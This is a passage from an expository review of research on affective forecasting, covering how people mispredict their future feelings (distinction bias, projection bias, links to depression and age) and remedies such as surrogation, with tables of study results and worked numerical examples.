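He chooses the wrong option when he overestimates his favourite by more than the other option, and the difference between those errors is larger than the gap between his forecasts, which is 20 points here. In case 1 the errors differ by only 10 points (20 − 10), so he still chooses correctly, but in case 2 they differ by 30 (30 − 0), so he doesn't. Even in case 1 he may pay too much extra for pottery, because he expects it to be better by 20 points when it is better by only 10.

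The average error in a study doesn't measure how often people choose badly, because someone who overestimates every option by the same amount still picks the one they will like best. Bad choices are probably more likely when one option is to leave things as they are, because people already know how that feels, so most of the error falls on the other option.

Wilson and Gilbert report that in research on loss aversion by Kermer and colleagues, most people refused a gamble with an even chance of winning $5 or losing $3, even though they would gain $1 on average. If they refused because they overestimated how much losing would hurt, the error led them to turn down a bet worth taking.

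People can also choose badly when their forecast is right. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, mention a choice between a small chocolate shaped like a heart and a large one shaped like a cockroach. Most people said they would choose the large one, but most also said they would enjoy the small one more. They seem to have thought it more rational to take more chocolate. So researchers who want to attribute a bad choice to a mistaken forecast have to ask people for the forecast as well.

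### Comparing two options and living with one

People often compare several options before choosing, but afterwards they live with only one. Hsee and Zhang describe a man who compared two pairs of loudspeakers in a shop and bought the uglier pair because it sounded slightly better. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day, and their looks soon annoyed him so much that he moved them to the basement.

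Comparing options directly tends to make people overestimate how much a difference between them will affect their happiness. This is called distinction bias. Hsee and Zhang expect it for differences of degree, such as between salaries of $60,000 and $70,000. They don't expect it for differences of kind, such as between an interesting job and a tedious one, because people can tell a job is tedious without comparing it with another.

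In their first study, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some compared four sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Others saw only one figure and rated how they would feel.

| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four | Happiness when seeing only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
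| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw only one sales figure were about equally happy with 80, 160 or 240 sales, while those who compared the figures expected a large difference in happiness. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with grades from a professor, comparing had almost no effect, presumably because students know how good a B is without seeing an A beside it.

Another study tested whether distinction bias leads to bad choices. Students at a Chinese university chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some chose for themselves and some for other students, and in both groups 65 per cent chose the failure with the larger chocolate. A separate set of students received one option without knowing about the alternative. The table shows how happy students were overall, on a scale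 from −4 to +4.

| Students | Failure and large chocolate | Success and small chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Had no choice | −0.71 | 2.41 |
| Chose for themselves | 0.09 | 2.61 |

When Hsee and Zhang asked another 33 students which option would make people happier, 66 per cent picked the failure with the large chocolate. This suggests that the choosers also expected that option to make them happier, rather than knowing it wouldn't and preferring the chocolate anyway.

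Hsee and Zhang attribute the mistaken choice to overestimating the effect of the larger chocolate. Students choosing for others expected it to give 2.20 points more happiness than the small one, but the students who had no choice enjoyed it no more. However, everyone who ate the large chocolate was writing about a failure at the time, which may have spoiled it. The forecasts for the chocolate also can't fully explain the choice. Adding the choosers' average forecasts for the task and the chocolate gives 2.09 for the failure option and 2.60 for the success option, which makes the success option slightly better. They must have given the chocolate extra weight when they judged each option as a whole. They also underestimated the effect of the task, expecting a difference of 2.71 points when it was 4.52.

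Later evidence on distinction bias is mixed. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the studies with 824 people recruited online. They replicated the poetry result, but it is weaker evidence about forecasting because everyone in that study only imagined how they would feel. They did not replicate the result of the other study, which compared predictions about short and long lists of positive or negative words with how people felt after reading one. They did not repeat the chocolate study, but Hsee and Zhang had found a similar pattern using noises and pictures. People preferred a softer noise with an ugly picture but were happier with a slightly louder noise and a picture of a cute baby.

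### Hunger, craving and other passing states

Many wants depend on the state a person is in when they choose. Psychologists call hunger, pain, fear and craving "hot" states, and being calm or well fed a "cold" state. When people in one state fail to appreciate how the other will feel or what it will make them do, this is called a hot-cold empathy gap. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of people who have just injected heroin and underestimate how much they will crave it later. This error is the opposite of the impact bias, because they expect the feeling to be weaker than it will be.

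Projection bias is a broader idea that also covers slow changes, such as getting used to a higher standard of living. It means predicting future tastes as if they will stay close to one's present state. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They express this in a formula:

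ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

Here u is utility, the satisfaction a person gets from something, and ũ is the utility they predict. The thing consumed is c, the person's future state is s, and their present state is s′. The strength of the bias is α, which runs from 0, where the person predicts correctly, to 1, where they assume their tastes won't change.

Suppose a box of pastries is worth £10 to a woman when she is hungry and £2 when she is full, and her α is 0.4. While hungry, she shops for something to eat after lunch the next day, when she will be full. She predicts that the pastries will be worth 0.6 × £2 + 0.4 × £10 = £5.20, so she pays £4 for a box that will be worth only £2 to her.

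Now suppose she shops while full, for an evening when she will be hungry. She predicts a value of 0.6 × £10 + 0.4 × £2 = £6.80, which is £3.20 too low. Her first forecast was wrong by the same amount, but this time she is right to buy the box at £4. If it cost £8, the error would stop her from buying something worth £10 to her.

Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found this pattern among office workers choosing a snack to receive a week later. The researchers approached them either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry, and offered to deliver the snack at one of those two times. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

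| State when choosing | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for their future hunger, but not enough. If the 78 and 26 per cent reflect people's real tastes when hungry and full, and percentages can stand in for utility, α is about 0.3 for hungry people who expected to be full (16 ÷ 52) and 0.4 for full people who expected to be hungry (22 ÷ 52). These estimates are rough because nobody in the table chose a snack to eat straight away.

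The bias may depend on what other information people have. In a supermarket study that Gilbert and Wilson describe, some shoppers ate a quarter of a pound of blueberry muffins before they went in. Shoppers without a shopping list bought fewer unplanned items if they had eaten the muffins, but the muffins made no difference for shoppers with a list. The hungry students in the spaghetti study also stopped relying on their hunger when they had time to think.

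Projection bias also affects how people value things they don't yet own. In a 2002 version of their paper, Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which students imagined owning a mug and predicted that they would sell it for $3.73 on average. Once they had the mug, they wanted $5.40.

Day-to-day changes in mood could also make people buy too many durable goods, such as cars, because most people who don't buy one day can come back another, while those who do buy can't easily return the goods. A person with only one chance to buy is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But if someone looks at a motorbike on ten separate days, with a one-in-five chance each time of being excited enough to buy it by mistake, he has an 89 per cent chance of buying it (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

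Loewenstein and colleagues say their account fits nearly all the evidence they know of on mispredicted tastes, with noise as a possible exception. People expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it, so they get even the direction of the change wrong. The researchers also point out that the simple formula gives a person the same α for every state, so someone who has never been addicted to cocaine would be as good at imagining addiction as at imagining thirst.

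### Avoiding what one would enjoy

Expecting too little pleasure can keep people from things they would like. In *The hedonic expectancy gap*, Burge (2026) argues that many people with no plans to change their habits want to change but expect the first steps to feel worse than they would. Health programmes may then treat them as unmotivated. Burge cites research in which people consistently underestimated how good they would feel after exercise.

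This evidence only partly supports the argument, because it concerns how people feel afterwards. The first ten minutes of a run may be as unpleasant as a beginner expects, even if she feels better than expected when she gets home. Burge suggests asking people to predict how a short trial will feel, then having them try it and rate it immediately. That would show whether they are wrong about the start, but he presents no new data. Without such a trial, someone who never starts cannot find out that she was wrong.

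### Wanting that does not aim at pleasure

Defining wanting as a prediction of liking works well for wanting a doughnut, but people also want things they don't expect to enjoy. In late-stage addiction, someone can feel a powerful urge to take a drug while neither expecting to like it nor liking it when he takes it. He has good reason to want the urge gone, but he has not mispredicted his feelings, so a better forecast would not help him.

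Some people knowingly accept unhappiness for the sake of something else. A woman who nurses her dying father may expect it to be exhausting and sad. If she then reports low happiness, this doesn't show that she wanted the wrong thing, because she wasn't doing it to feel good. (Whether she should give her own happiness more weight is a separate, moral question.) To show that she had miswanted, a researcher would need to know that she expected to feel better than she did, and that she chose to nurse him because of that expectation. Even if she had wrongly expected the work to be peaceful, she might still make the same choice again.

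## Who predicts their feelings well and who does not

Most of the errors described so far are averages, and people in the same study can differ widely. Researchers test whether the size of people's errors is related to their personality, age or mental health. The results can mislead, because a trait can change someone's error by changing how they later feel, without changing their forecast.

Suppose Hana is usually cheerful and Igor is usually gloomy. Both are about to change jobs, and they make the same forecasts for their first month, on scales from 0 to 100.

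| Person | Happiness: forecast | Happiness: felt | Error | Distress: forecast | Distress: felt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Igor | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Igor's gloominess changed what he felt but not what he forecast, since Hana made exactly the same forecasts. He was 20 points less happy than he predicted and as distressed as he predicted. His gloominess therefore didn't make him forecast too much happiness or give him insight into his distress, though he seems too optimistic about the first and perfectly realistic about the second.

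The general rule, where F is the forecast, X the experience and T the trait, is:

cov(F − X, T) = cov(F, T) − cov(X, T)

Covariance (cov) measures how much two things rise and fall together. A trait that is unrelated to people's forecasts will still covary with their errors if it covaries with their feelings.

Many researchers therefore adjust for experience, in effect comparing the forecasts of people who went on to feel the same. This can also mislead. Suppose depressed people's distress averages 60 and healthy people's 20, and each group forecasts its own average correctly. People whose week differs from their group's average foresee only half of the difference. A depressed person who had a good week and felt 40 would have forecast 50, while a healthy person who had a bad week and felt 40 would have forecast 30. After adjustment, depressed people seem to expect too much distress, although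 neither group is wrong on average. A result is more convincing when both methods produce it.

### Depression, anxiety and hypomania

Psychologists have two opposing theories about how depression affects forecasts. As Zetsche (2019) explains, Beck's cognitive theory of depression implies that depressed people expect their mood to be worse than it will be. According to the theory of depressive realism, depressed people judge more accurately than others because they lack the usual optimism. Which theory is right matters for treatment, since a therapist can try to correct a biased forecast but has little reason to dispute an accurate one.

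*Biases in Affective Forecasting and Recall in Individuals With Depression and Anxiety* (Wenze, Gunthert and German, 2012) followed 120 undergraduates who rated their mood four times a day for a week. Students with more symptoms of depression or anxiety overestimated their negative mood by more than other students did, and those with more symptoms of depression also overestimated their positive mood by less. However, few students in an ordinary undergraduate sample have severe symptoms, and the anxiety questionnaire mostly covered physical signs of fear, not worry.

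Mathersul and Ruscio (2019), in *Forecasting the Future, Remembering the Past*, raise both problems and cite a study of Valentine's Day by Hoerger and colleagues. A month before the holiday, 325 people predicted how they would feel on three days around it. Those with more dysphoria (low mood that may fall short of clinical depression) overestimated their bad feelings by more. The correlation was .44 with scores adjusted for actual feelings and .35 with simple differences between predicted and actual feelings. Dysphoric people presumably also felt worse at the time, which would make their overestimates look smaller, but the simple differences still show the bias. Hoerger and colleagues found no similar bias for anxiety or for hypomania, a milder form of mania, once they separated the effects of the three.

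Mathersul and Ruscio studied 145 adults who had been diagnosed with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder (persistent worry that is hard to control), or both, or who had no history of mental illness. Participants predicted, on a scale from 0 to 4, how strongly they would feel three negative and three positive emotions over the coming week. An electronic diary then prompted them to rate the same emotions eight times a day. Each error in the table is the difference between a group's average prediction and its average diary rating.

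| Group | Negative: forecast | Negative: felt | Error | Positive: forecast | Positive: felt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disorder | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 2.56 | 1.66 | 0.90 |
| Anxiety | 1.93 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 2.10 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Depression | 2.34 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.72 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Both disorders | 2.39 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.65 | 1.17 | 0.48 |

All four groups expected stronger positive and negative feelings than they had. The three groups with a disorder overestimated their negative feelings by about twice as many points as the healthy group, and a clear difference remained after adjusting for what people felt. But healthy people overestimated the most in proportion to their feelings. They forecast 2.6 times as much negative feeling as they reported, while people with depression forecast about twice as much.

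Depression and anxiety often occur together, so Mathersul and Ruscio also rated how severe each was in every participant. When they analysed the two ratings together, more severe depression went with more pessimistic forecasts, while more severe anxiety went with more negative memories of the week. The link between anxiety and memory is surprising, because worry is usually about the future. But anxiety and depression differed little in how they related to memory. For remembered negative feelings, the standardised coefficients were .16 for anxiety and .13 for depression, and only the anxiety coefficient was significant.

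Memory may help explain why pessimistic forecasts persist. People with depression alone forecast an average negative feeling of 2.34 for the week, but their ratings during the week averaged only 1.20. Afterward, they recalled an average of 2.28, so their forecasts would have seemed accurate to them.

*Affective forecasting dynamics as an early intervention target in depression* describes earlier experiments as consistently finding that depressed people lack the usual optimism about future pleasure. But Mathersul and Ruscio discuss a study by Wu and colleagues that found no difference when people predicted how they would feel during a particular activity in the next hour or two. Depressed and healthy people both predicted their pleasure accurately and overestimated their displeasure. Mathersul and Ruscio suggest that depression mainly affects broad forecasts about more distant times. The Valentine's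 Day study complicates this explanation because people predicted their reactions to a particular event, though they did so a month ahead. Distance in time may therefore matter more than whether the forecast is about a particular event.

### Are depressed people more realistic?

In a week-long study, depressed people predicted their negative feelings less accurately than healthy people did, so the study doesn't support depressive realism (the idea that depressed people judge things more accurately) for those feelings. Depressed people predicted their positive feelings more accurately than healthy people did, though the groups' simple errors differed only marginally (p = .09) and the difference was clear only after adjustment for experience.

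If most people expect too much pleasure, anyone who expects less of everything will tend to be closer, so this smaller error doesn't require any special insight. And healthy people don't always expect too much. *Biased Affective Forecasting* reports that 85 young adults expected positive feeling at 50 per cent of the highest possible score and later had 56 per cent. A pessimist in that group would have been less accurate than the others.

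Realism could also mean relative accuracy, such as knowing which weeks will be better than others. The averages in the table can't show whether depression impairs this. Among the 85 young adults, forecasts and experience correlated at .45 for positive feelings and .43 for negative ones. A fair test would calculate such correlations separately for depressed and healthy people and compare them. Pooling the groups would inflate the correlation, as it did in the 2008 election study.

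Other disorders may affect forecasts differently. *Social affective forecasting and social anhedonia in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* compared how people expected to feel during individual social interactions with how they actually felt. People with these disorders predicted their negative emotions less accurately than the comparison group, but predicted their positive emotions about as accurately.

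### Overlooking one's own temperament

People can mispredict their feelings because they overlook their own personality, as Quoidbach and Dunn (2010) found in *Personality Neglect*. Students predicted how they would feel two weeks after receiving their grades. Those who were generally happier did not predict more happiness than others, but they later felt more. In a second study, people predicted their reactions to Barack Obama's election. They did not account for their own optimism or neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions), though both traits were related to how they later felt.

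Quoidbach and Dunn found that a sunny or gloomy disposition may predict later happiness better than any specific event does (Association for Psychological Science, *People Neglect Who They Really Are When Predicting Their Own Future Happiness*). If so, a student who wants to know how she will feel two weeks after an exam could learn more from her usual mood than from her likely grade.

People do sometimes take their temperament into account, however. In Moeck and colleagues' study of everyday forecasts, people who expected a better week than others generally had one. The patients in Mathersul and Ruscio's study also expected far more negative feeling than healthy people did. Both studies asked about the coming week without naming an event, so people had little to base their forecasts on except how they usually feel. When asked about an exam or an election, people may think about the result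 and overlook their temperament, which would be a form of the focusing illusion.

People may also think the question asks how they will feel about the result, as many did in the studies by Levine and colleagues. Researchers could test whether this explains part of the apparent neglect of temperament by asking for separate forecasts of feelings about the grade and of general mood, then checking whether temperament affects only the mood forecasts.

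### Younger and older adults

Age can change the direction of the error. In *Divergent directions of bias*, Feng and Lu (2026) studied 34 students (average age 21) and 34 older adults (average age 74) in Shenyang, China. Participants read descriptions of five positive and five negative pictures and predicted how pleasant or unpleasant each would make them feel. A week later they saw the pictures and rated their feelings.

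The students overestimated how good the positive pictures would make them feel, while the older adults underestimated it. Each error was about half a standard deviation of the errors in the whole sample. The two errors nearly cancelled out across all 68 people because they ran in opposite directions. Neither group made a reliable error about the negative pictures.

Most of this age difference came from what people felt. The older adults forecast somewhat more pleasure than the students, so they were not more pessimistic. When they saw the pictures, they felt even more pleasure, and the gap between the groups was about three times as wide as in the forecasts.

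Feng and Lu also tested whether affective working memory, the ability to hold a feeling in mind, explains who forecasts well. In their task, participants looked at a picture, kept the feeling in mind for three seconds, and then judged whether a second picture made them feel more or less strongly. According to Feng and Lu, earlier experiments by Frank and colleagues found that people who did better at this task forecast their feelings more accurately, including those about the 2020 American presidential election. Ordinary working memory did not help in the same way.

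The older adults judged about 67 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the students, but this didn't explain the difference in their forecasts. If affective working memory makes forecasts more accurate, students who are good at the task should overestimate less, and older adults who are good at it should underestimate less. Feng and Lu found no sign of this pattern (p = .83). With only 68 people and five pictures of each kind, they could have missed a moderate effect, so their result casts some doubt on the earlier finding but doesn't refute it.

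The pattern of older people underestimating pleasure and younger people overestimating it doesn't hold in every setting. Feng and Lu describe a study by Wootton and colleagues in which younger and older adults predicted how they would feel during a short conversation with a stranger. Both groups made similar errors and underestimated their positive feelings. People of any age may expect too little pleasure because reading about a picture or a conversation is less vivid than seeing or having it. That explanation doesn't fit the students' overestimates of the positive pictures, which Feng and Lu don't fully explain.

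### Does one person keep making the same error?

Advice tailored to one person is useful only if that person tends to repeat the same errors. Someone who expected a house move to be worse than it was might make the same mistake about the next one, or the mistake might have come from something specific to that move.

Patel and Urry argue that if the error depends on which emotion people predict, it can't simply reflect a person's general forecasting ability. That is true, but some people could still consistently make larger errors than others. For example, everyone might overestimate anxiety more than sadness, while the same people make the largest errors about both. Researchers need to test whether a person's error about one set of events predicts their error about another.

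In Feng and Lu's data, people's errors about the positive pictures correlated only .15 with their errors about the negative ones. With a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.09 to .37. Scores based on five pictures are also imprecise, which weakens any correlation between them. If half of the variation in each score were noise, the underlying correlation would be about .30 (.15 ÷ .5), which is still modest. But someone could consistently overestimate pleasure without misjudging displeasure, so a better test of consistency would compare errors about one set of pleasant events with errors about another.

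Even a consistent error may not reflect a lack of skill. If Igor ignores his gloominess before every event, he will keep overestimating his happiness, while Hana, who forecasts the same way but isn't gloomy, will keep being right. Igor needs to remember how he usually feels rather than get better at imagining events.

Errors may also change with a person's health. Mathersul and Ruscio cite a study by Thompson and colleagues in which people who had recovered from depression forecast their feelings as accurately as people who had never been depressed. The recovered group had only 21 members, which is enough to detect a difference as large as the one Mathersul and Ruscio found among currently depressed people, but the study could have missed a much smaller one. The result suggests that much of the pessimism is part of the illness and fades with it. Following the same people into and out of depression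 would be a better test, since those who recover may have been less pessimistic to begin with.

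## What reduces the errors, and whether they serve a purpose

Repeated experience of an event may not make people better at predicting how it will feel. Ayton, Pott and Elwakili (2007), in *Affective forecasting: Why can't people predict their emotions?*, asked driving test candidates to predict how they would feel if they failed. Those who did fail overestimated how long their disappointment would last, and candidates with more experience of failing predicted no more accurately than the others. People who fail repeatedly may differ from first-time candidates in other ways, such as having more at stake, so the comparison can't prove that they learned nothing. Still, they had already failed the same kind of test, and people rarely get a better chance to learn from experience.

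### Why experience teaches so little

To learn from a wrong forecast, people have to compare it with what they later felt, and they can misremember either one. For example, holidaymakers who had enjoyed a cycling trip less than they expected later recalled enjoying it as much as they had expected.

Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, found that people can also misremember their forecasts as closer to what they later felt. A football fan who expected a defeat to ruin her week, and then felt fine, may believe afterwards that she had expected to feel fine. The table shows three of their studies. In the jellybean study, students predicted how much they would enjoy a flavour after eating their favourite and after eating their least favourite, and the figures are the differences between the two ratings.

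| What people predicted | People | Forecast | Felt | Forecast as remembered | Share of the error hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General happiness after a Super Bowl defeat (1–7) | 19 | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 | 55% |
| Happiness about losing the 2008 election (1–9) | 73 | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 65% |
| Effect of the previous jellybean (millimetres on a line) | 30 | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 89% |

The election result also bears on the dispute about how researchers word their questions. Levine and colleagues found that McCain supporters correctly predicted how they would feel about Obama's victory one to three days later. Meyvis and colleagues asked about it a week later and found that McCain supporters had overestimated their unhappiness by 0.84 points. People may predict their first reaction better than how it will fade, though the samples also differed, as one study used students and the other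 a national panel.

Meyvis and colleagues tested whether present feelings distort the memory of a forecast. They played either cheerful Mozart or sombre Mahler to 52 students, then asked how happy the students had expected to be if Obama won the Democratic nomination. Students listening to Mozart recalled expecting 6.75 on a 9-point scale, and those listening to Mahler 5.54 (p = .050). None of them had written down a forecast at the time, so the study shows that the music affected what they recalled but not who remembered wrongly.

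Meyvis and colleagues also tested whether people learn more when they remember their forecasts correctly. They asked 40 students how happy they would be at the end of term if they did or didn't make an important purchase. The students expected it to matter a lot, but those who bought the item were no happier than those who didn't. At the end of term, students who remembered their forecasts fairly well rated the effect of such purchases on happiness 0.71 points lower than before, on a 7-point scale. Those who remembered them badly lowered their ratings by 0.27 points. The link was weak (p = .055), and careful students may both remember better and learn more.

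A randomised experiment gives better evidence. After eating the jellybeans, 22 of 53 students saw the sheet with their original forecasts, which the experimenters said was there to keep each person's papers together. All the students then made the same kind of forecast about ice cream. Those who had seen the sheet predicted an effect 31.8 points smaller than they had predicted for jellybeans, while the others reduced theirs by 11.9 points (p = .024). Keeping a written record of one's forecasts may be a simple remedy. But nobody ate the ice cream, so the experiment does not show whether the reminder made the forecasts more accurate.

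People who remember both their forecast and how they felt may still not forecast better, because they can treat what they learned as a fact about one event. In an earlier jellybean study, people correctly recalled that the previous flavour had made no difference, but still expected the order to matter for ice cream and songs. People who had received bad results on a personality test expected similar results to bother them less in future. But they had probably decided that the test was worthless, which would teach them nothing about coping with a divorce. Wilson and Gilbert add that people sometimes credit their unexpected resilience to an outside agent such as fate. If they think they recovered only because of that agent, they have no reason to expect to recover as quickly next time.

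Coping can also get in the way of learning. A week after the driving test, people who had failed rated their chances of passing lower than they had just before it. Failure is a sign they were less ready than they had thought, but the size of the change was also related to their initial disappointment. Ayton and colleagues suggest that people lower this estimate to help themselves recover. A candidate who decides she never had much chance may feel better, but she loses track of what she had expected.

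### Remedies that make forecasts milder

A remedy can make forecasts less extreme without making them more accurate, because it may turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Researchers can rule this out only by checking the new forecasts against what people later feel.

The diary exercise, in which people think through the rest of their week, clearly made football fans' forecasts milder, but the evidence that it made them more accurate was weak. In a second study, Ayton and colleagues tried two related exercises and found that thinking about the future in concrete detail made forecasts less extreme, while thinking about it more abstractly did not. If people overestimate because they forget how ordinary most of their days will be, a general reminder that life goes on may be too vague to help.

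Self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something they value, is a more direct attempt to correct immune neglect. It is meant to activate people's psychological defences before they make a forecast, so that an imagined setback looks as manageable as a real one would. Psychologists tested it in two experiments with 61 and 47 students. Some students affirmed their most important value, by agreeing with statements that reflected it or writing an essay about it, while others did the same with a value that mattered little to them. All the students then imagined either an unexpected bill or refund from their university and predicted how they would feel immediately afterwards, on a scale from 1 (bad) to 9 (good).

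| Imagined event | Important value | Unimportant value |
|---|---|---|
| $300 bill, first experiment | 5.44 | 2.87 |
| $600 refund, first experiment | 8.12 | 8.21 |
| $300 bill, second experiment | 3.93 | 2.01 |
| $300 refund, second experiment | 7.19 | 7.87 |

Self-affirmation made students expect to feel better about the bill but had no reliable effect on their forecasts about the refund, as one would expect if it works on defences against distress. It did not seem to work by making students think about other things, since how much they said they had focused on the bill didn't explain the effect.

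The students never received a bill or a refund, so nobody knows whose forecasts were more accurate. In the first experiment, those who had affirmed an important value expected to feel slightly better than neutral right after learning that they owed $300, which seems too cheerful. Gilbert and Wilson's team also tried self-affirmation. Their report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced by the grants database Grantome, describes it as a new way to correct forecasting errors but gives no figures.

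Reminding people how they recovered from past misfortunes could confirm their error if they remember those misfortunes as being as bad as they had feared. The first memories that come to mind may also be unusual. Someone thinking of a time she missed a train may pick the one that made her miss a wedding, without noticing how unusual that was. PsyBlog's *Impact Bias* advises deliberately recalling one's worst experience, citing a 2005 study by Carey Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson. This may help because someone who deliberately recalls her worst missed train knows that the next one will probably be less bad. It corrects for an unrepresentative memory but doesn't remind her that she recovered. The driving test results also give little reason for optimism, since people who had already got over one failure forecast no better. A note written a week after the last failure would probably help more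 than trying to remember it.

### Asking someone who has had the experience

Surrogation avoids imagination altogether. People who use it predict their own feelings from the reports of someone who has already had the experience.

Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with five-minute speed dates. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 women and eight men took part. Before their dates, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time listed details such as his age, height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each of these women predicted how much she would enjoy the date and rated it afterwards. The paper's comparison includes 25 women, presumably because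 the other eight went first and supplied the ratings shown to the others.

The women who saw only a stranger's rating made errors about half as large as those made by the women who saw the profile. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Again, those who knew only how someone else had reacted made more accurate predictions than those who had information about the evaluation itself.

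These experiments compared forecasts with later feelings, so they show an improvement in accuracy, which most tests of the other remedies don't. But 25 women is a small group, and both experiments concerned short events and immediate feelings. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert makes the much broader claim that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is more useful than knowing anything about the experience itself, but two laboratory studies can't establish that for choosing a career or having a child.

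People don't seem to want this help. The women expected the profile to be more useful than the rating, and Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that both groups still preferred a profile for their next date. Gilbert and Wilson's team later found the same reluctance in Korea. They also found that people expected a friend's report to help more than a stranger's, though both were equally useful.

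### When other people are a poor guide

In a simple model, surrogation should work when its average squared error is smaller than that of imagining the event. Suppose people's enjoyment of the event varies around an average with a standard deviation of σ. Copying one randomly chosen stranger's rating gives an average squared error of 2σ², because both the stranger and the forecaster differ from that average. Using the average rating of n strangers reduces the error to σ²(1 + 1/n). Imagining the event gives an average squared error of b² + s², where b is the bias forecasters share and s is the standard deviation of their individual errors around it.

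If b is 20 and s is 15 on a 100-point scale, the typical error from imagination (the square root of the average squared error) is 25 points. The table compares this with the typical error from asking strangers.

| How much people's reactions vary (σ) | One stranger | Average of ten strangers | Imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 28 | 21 | 25 |
| 30 | 42 | 31 | 25 |

When people react alike, one stranger's report is enough. When their reactions differ more, a person needs several reports, and when they differ a great deal, even ten are worse than imagination. Gilbert also expects surrogation, or relying on other people's reports, to fail where reactions vary widely, according to Harvard Magazine. Most people dislike having a tooth drilled, so one patient's account is useful. But an opera lover and someone who hates opera should not rely on each other's reports of a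 performance.

People can predict their enjoyment better than the table suggests if they ask others who resemble them in ways that affect it, as when an opera lover asks other opera lovers. A friend should then be a better guide than a stranger, but only if the friend has similar tastes in the thing being predicted. People may overestimate how often friends share their tastes, which would explain why they expected more from friends than they got.

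Surrogation also can't show who will react most strongly to the same event, such as a positive HIV test, because patients who relied on the same earlier patient's report would all make the same forecast. It is more useful to one person choosing between several options, because each option has its own reports.

In everyday life, the people who can report on an experience have often chosen it. Most cruise passengers expected to like cruises, so they may be poor guides for someone who has always avoided boats. In the laboratory, the researchers decided who met whom, which removes much of this problem. Recent reports are also more useful, because people remember past happiness badly.

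### Do exaggerated forecasts make people try harder?

Correcting forecasts might have a downside if exaggeration helps people reach their goals. Morewedge and Buechel suggest in *Motivated underpinnings of the impact bias in affective forecasts* (2013) that people exaggerate how an event will make them feel in order to motivate themselves to bring it about.

In one of four experiments, people who had chosen which of two events to try to bring about showed a larger impact bias than people who had yet to choose. In two others, the bias was larger when people could still influence an outcome than when it was settled but still unknown to them. In the fourth, making people's forecasts more or less extreme changed how hard they worked for the outcome.

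Comparing outcomes people can still influence with ones that are settled but unknown is a good test, because people are uncertain about both. But someone still working towards a result probably thinks about it more, so focalism could also make their forecast more extreme. The experiment on effort shows that extreme forecasts can motivate people, but not that people exaggerate for that reason.

Motivation also can't be the only cause of the impact bias. The students in the housing lottery couldn't influence the draw, yet their error was one of the largest in the field. The German widows and widowers underestimated their recovery from a death that had already happened.

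*“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn't so bad”?* points out that most work on affective forecasting concerns single decisions or events, not tasks that need sustained effort. Such tasks involve at least two forecasts, one about the result and one about the work. A runner who overestimates how proud she will feel after a marathon may train harder. If she also overestimates how unpleasant each training run will be, she may skip the runs.

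### Could natural selection have favoured the error?

Exaggerated forecasts could motivate people without having evolved to do so. They could be a side effect of how attention works that is sometimes useful. But the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have proposed a model in which natural selection would favour exaggerated forecasts. An invented example about a woman who fishes for food illustrates the reasoning.

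1. Her feelings guide her choices, but they have a limited range, say from 0 to 10, and she can't notice very small differences. If that range had to cover every catch from none to a thousand fish, two fish and three would feel the same.
2. It is therefore useful for her feelings to adjust to her circumstances. If she usually catches two fish, two feels like a 5 and three feels clearly better. After she moves to a lake where she usually catches ten, ten comes to feel like a 5, and she can tell a good day there from a bad one.
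3. This adjustment creates a problem before she moves. If she foresaw it, she would expect to feel like a 5 at either lake and would have no reason to make a hard journey, even though more food would help her raise more children.
4. She will make the journey if she judges the new lake by her present feelings, by which ten fish would be a 9. Women who made this mistake would have more surviving children than women who forecast correctly, so selection could favour the mistake.

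The woman shows a durability bias because she expects her happiness to stay at 9, but it soon returns to 5. The argument explains how selection could have led people to adapt without foreseeing that they would, but it doesn't show that selection actually produced this error. To support the evolutionary claim, researchers would need to test predictions that other explanations don't make.

The argument also explains only some of the errors. It concerns adaptation, so it doesn't explain why the students who went through breakups were already less distressed at their first report than they had predicted. It doesn't explain why people underestimate how good they will feel after exercise or during a conversation with a stranger either, since expecting too little pleasure from something useful would discourage them from doing it.

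### Is the error good for the person who makes it?

Natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits make them happy. In the fishing example, the woman accepts a hard journey because she wrongly expects it to bring lasting happiness. She may still be glad to feed her children better, but if she moved only to feel happier, the error worked against her.

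An exaggerated forecast can also make someone work for a goal that isn't worth the effort. Suppose a prize would give a student 4 points of happiness, but the work needed to win it would lower her happiness by 5. If she expects 8 points from the prize, she will do the work and end up 1 point worse off.

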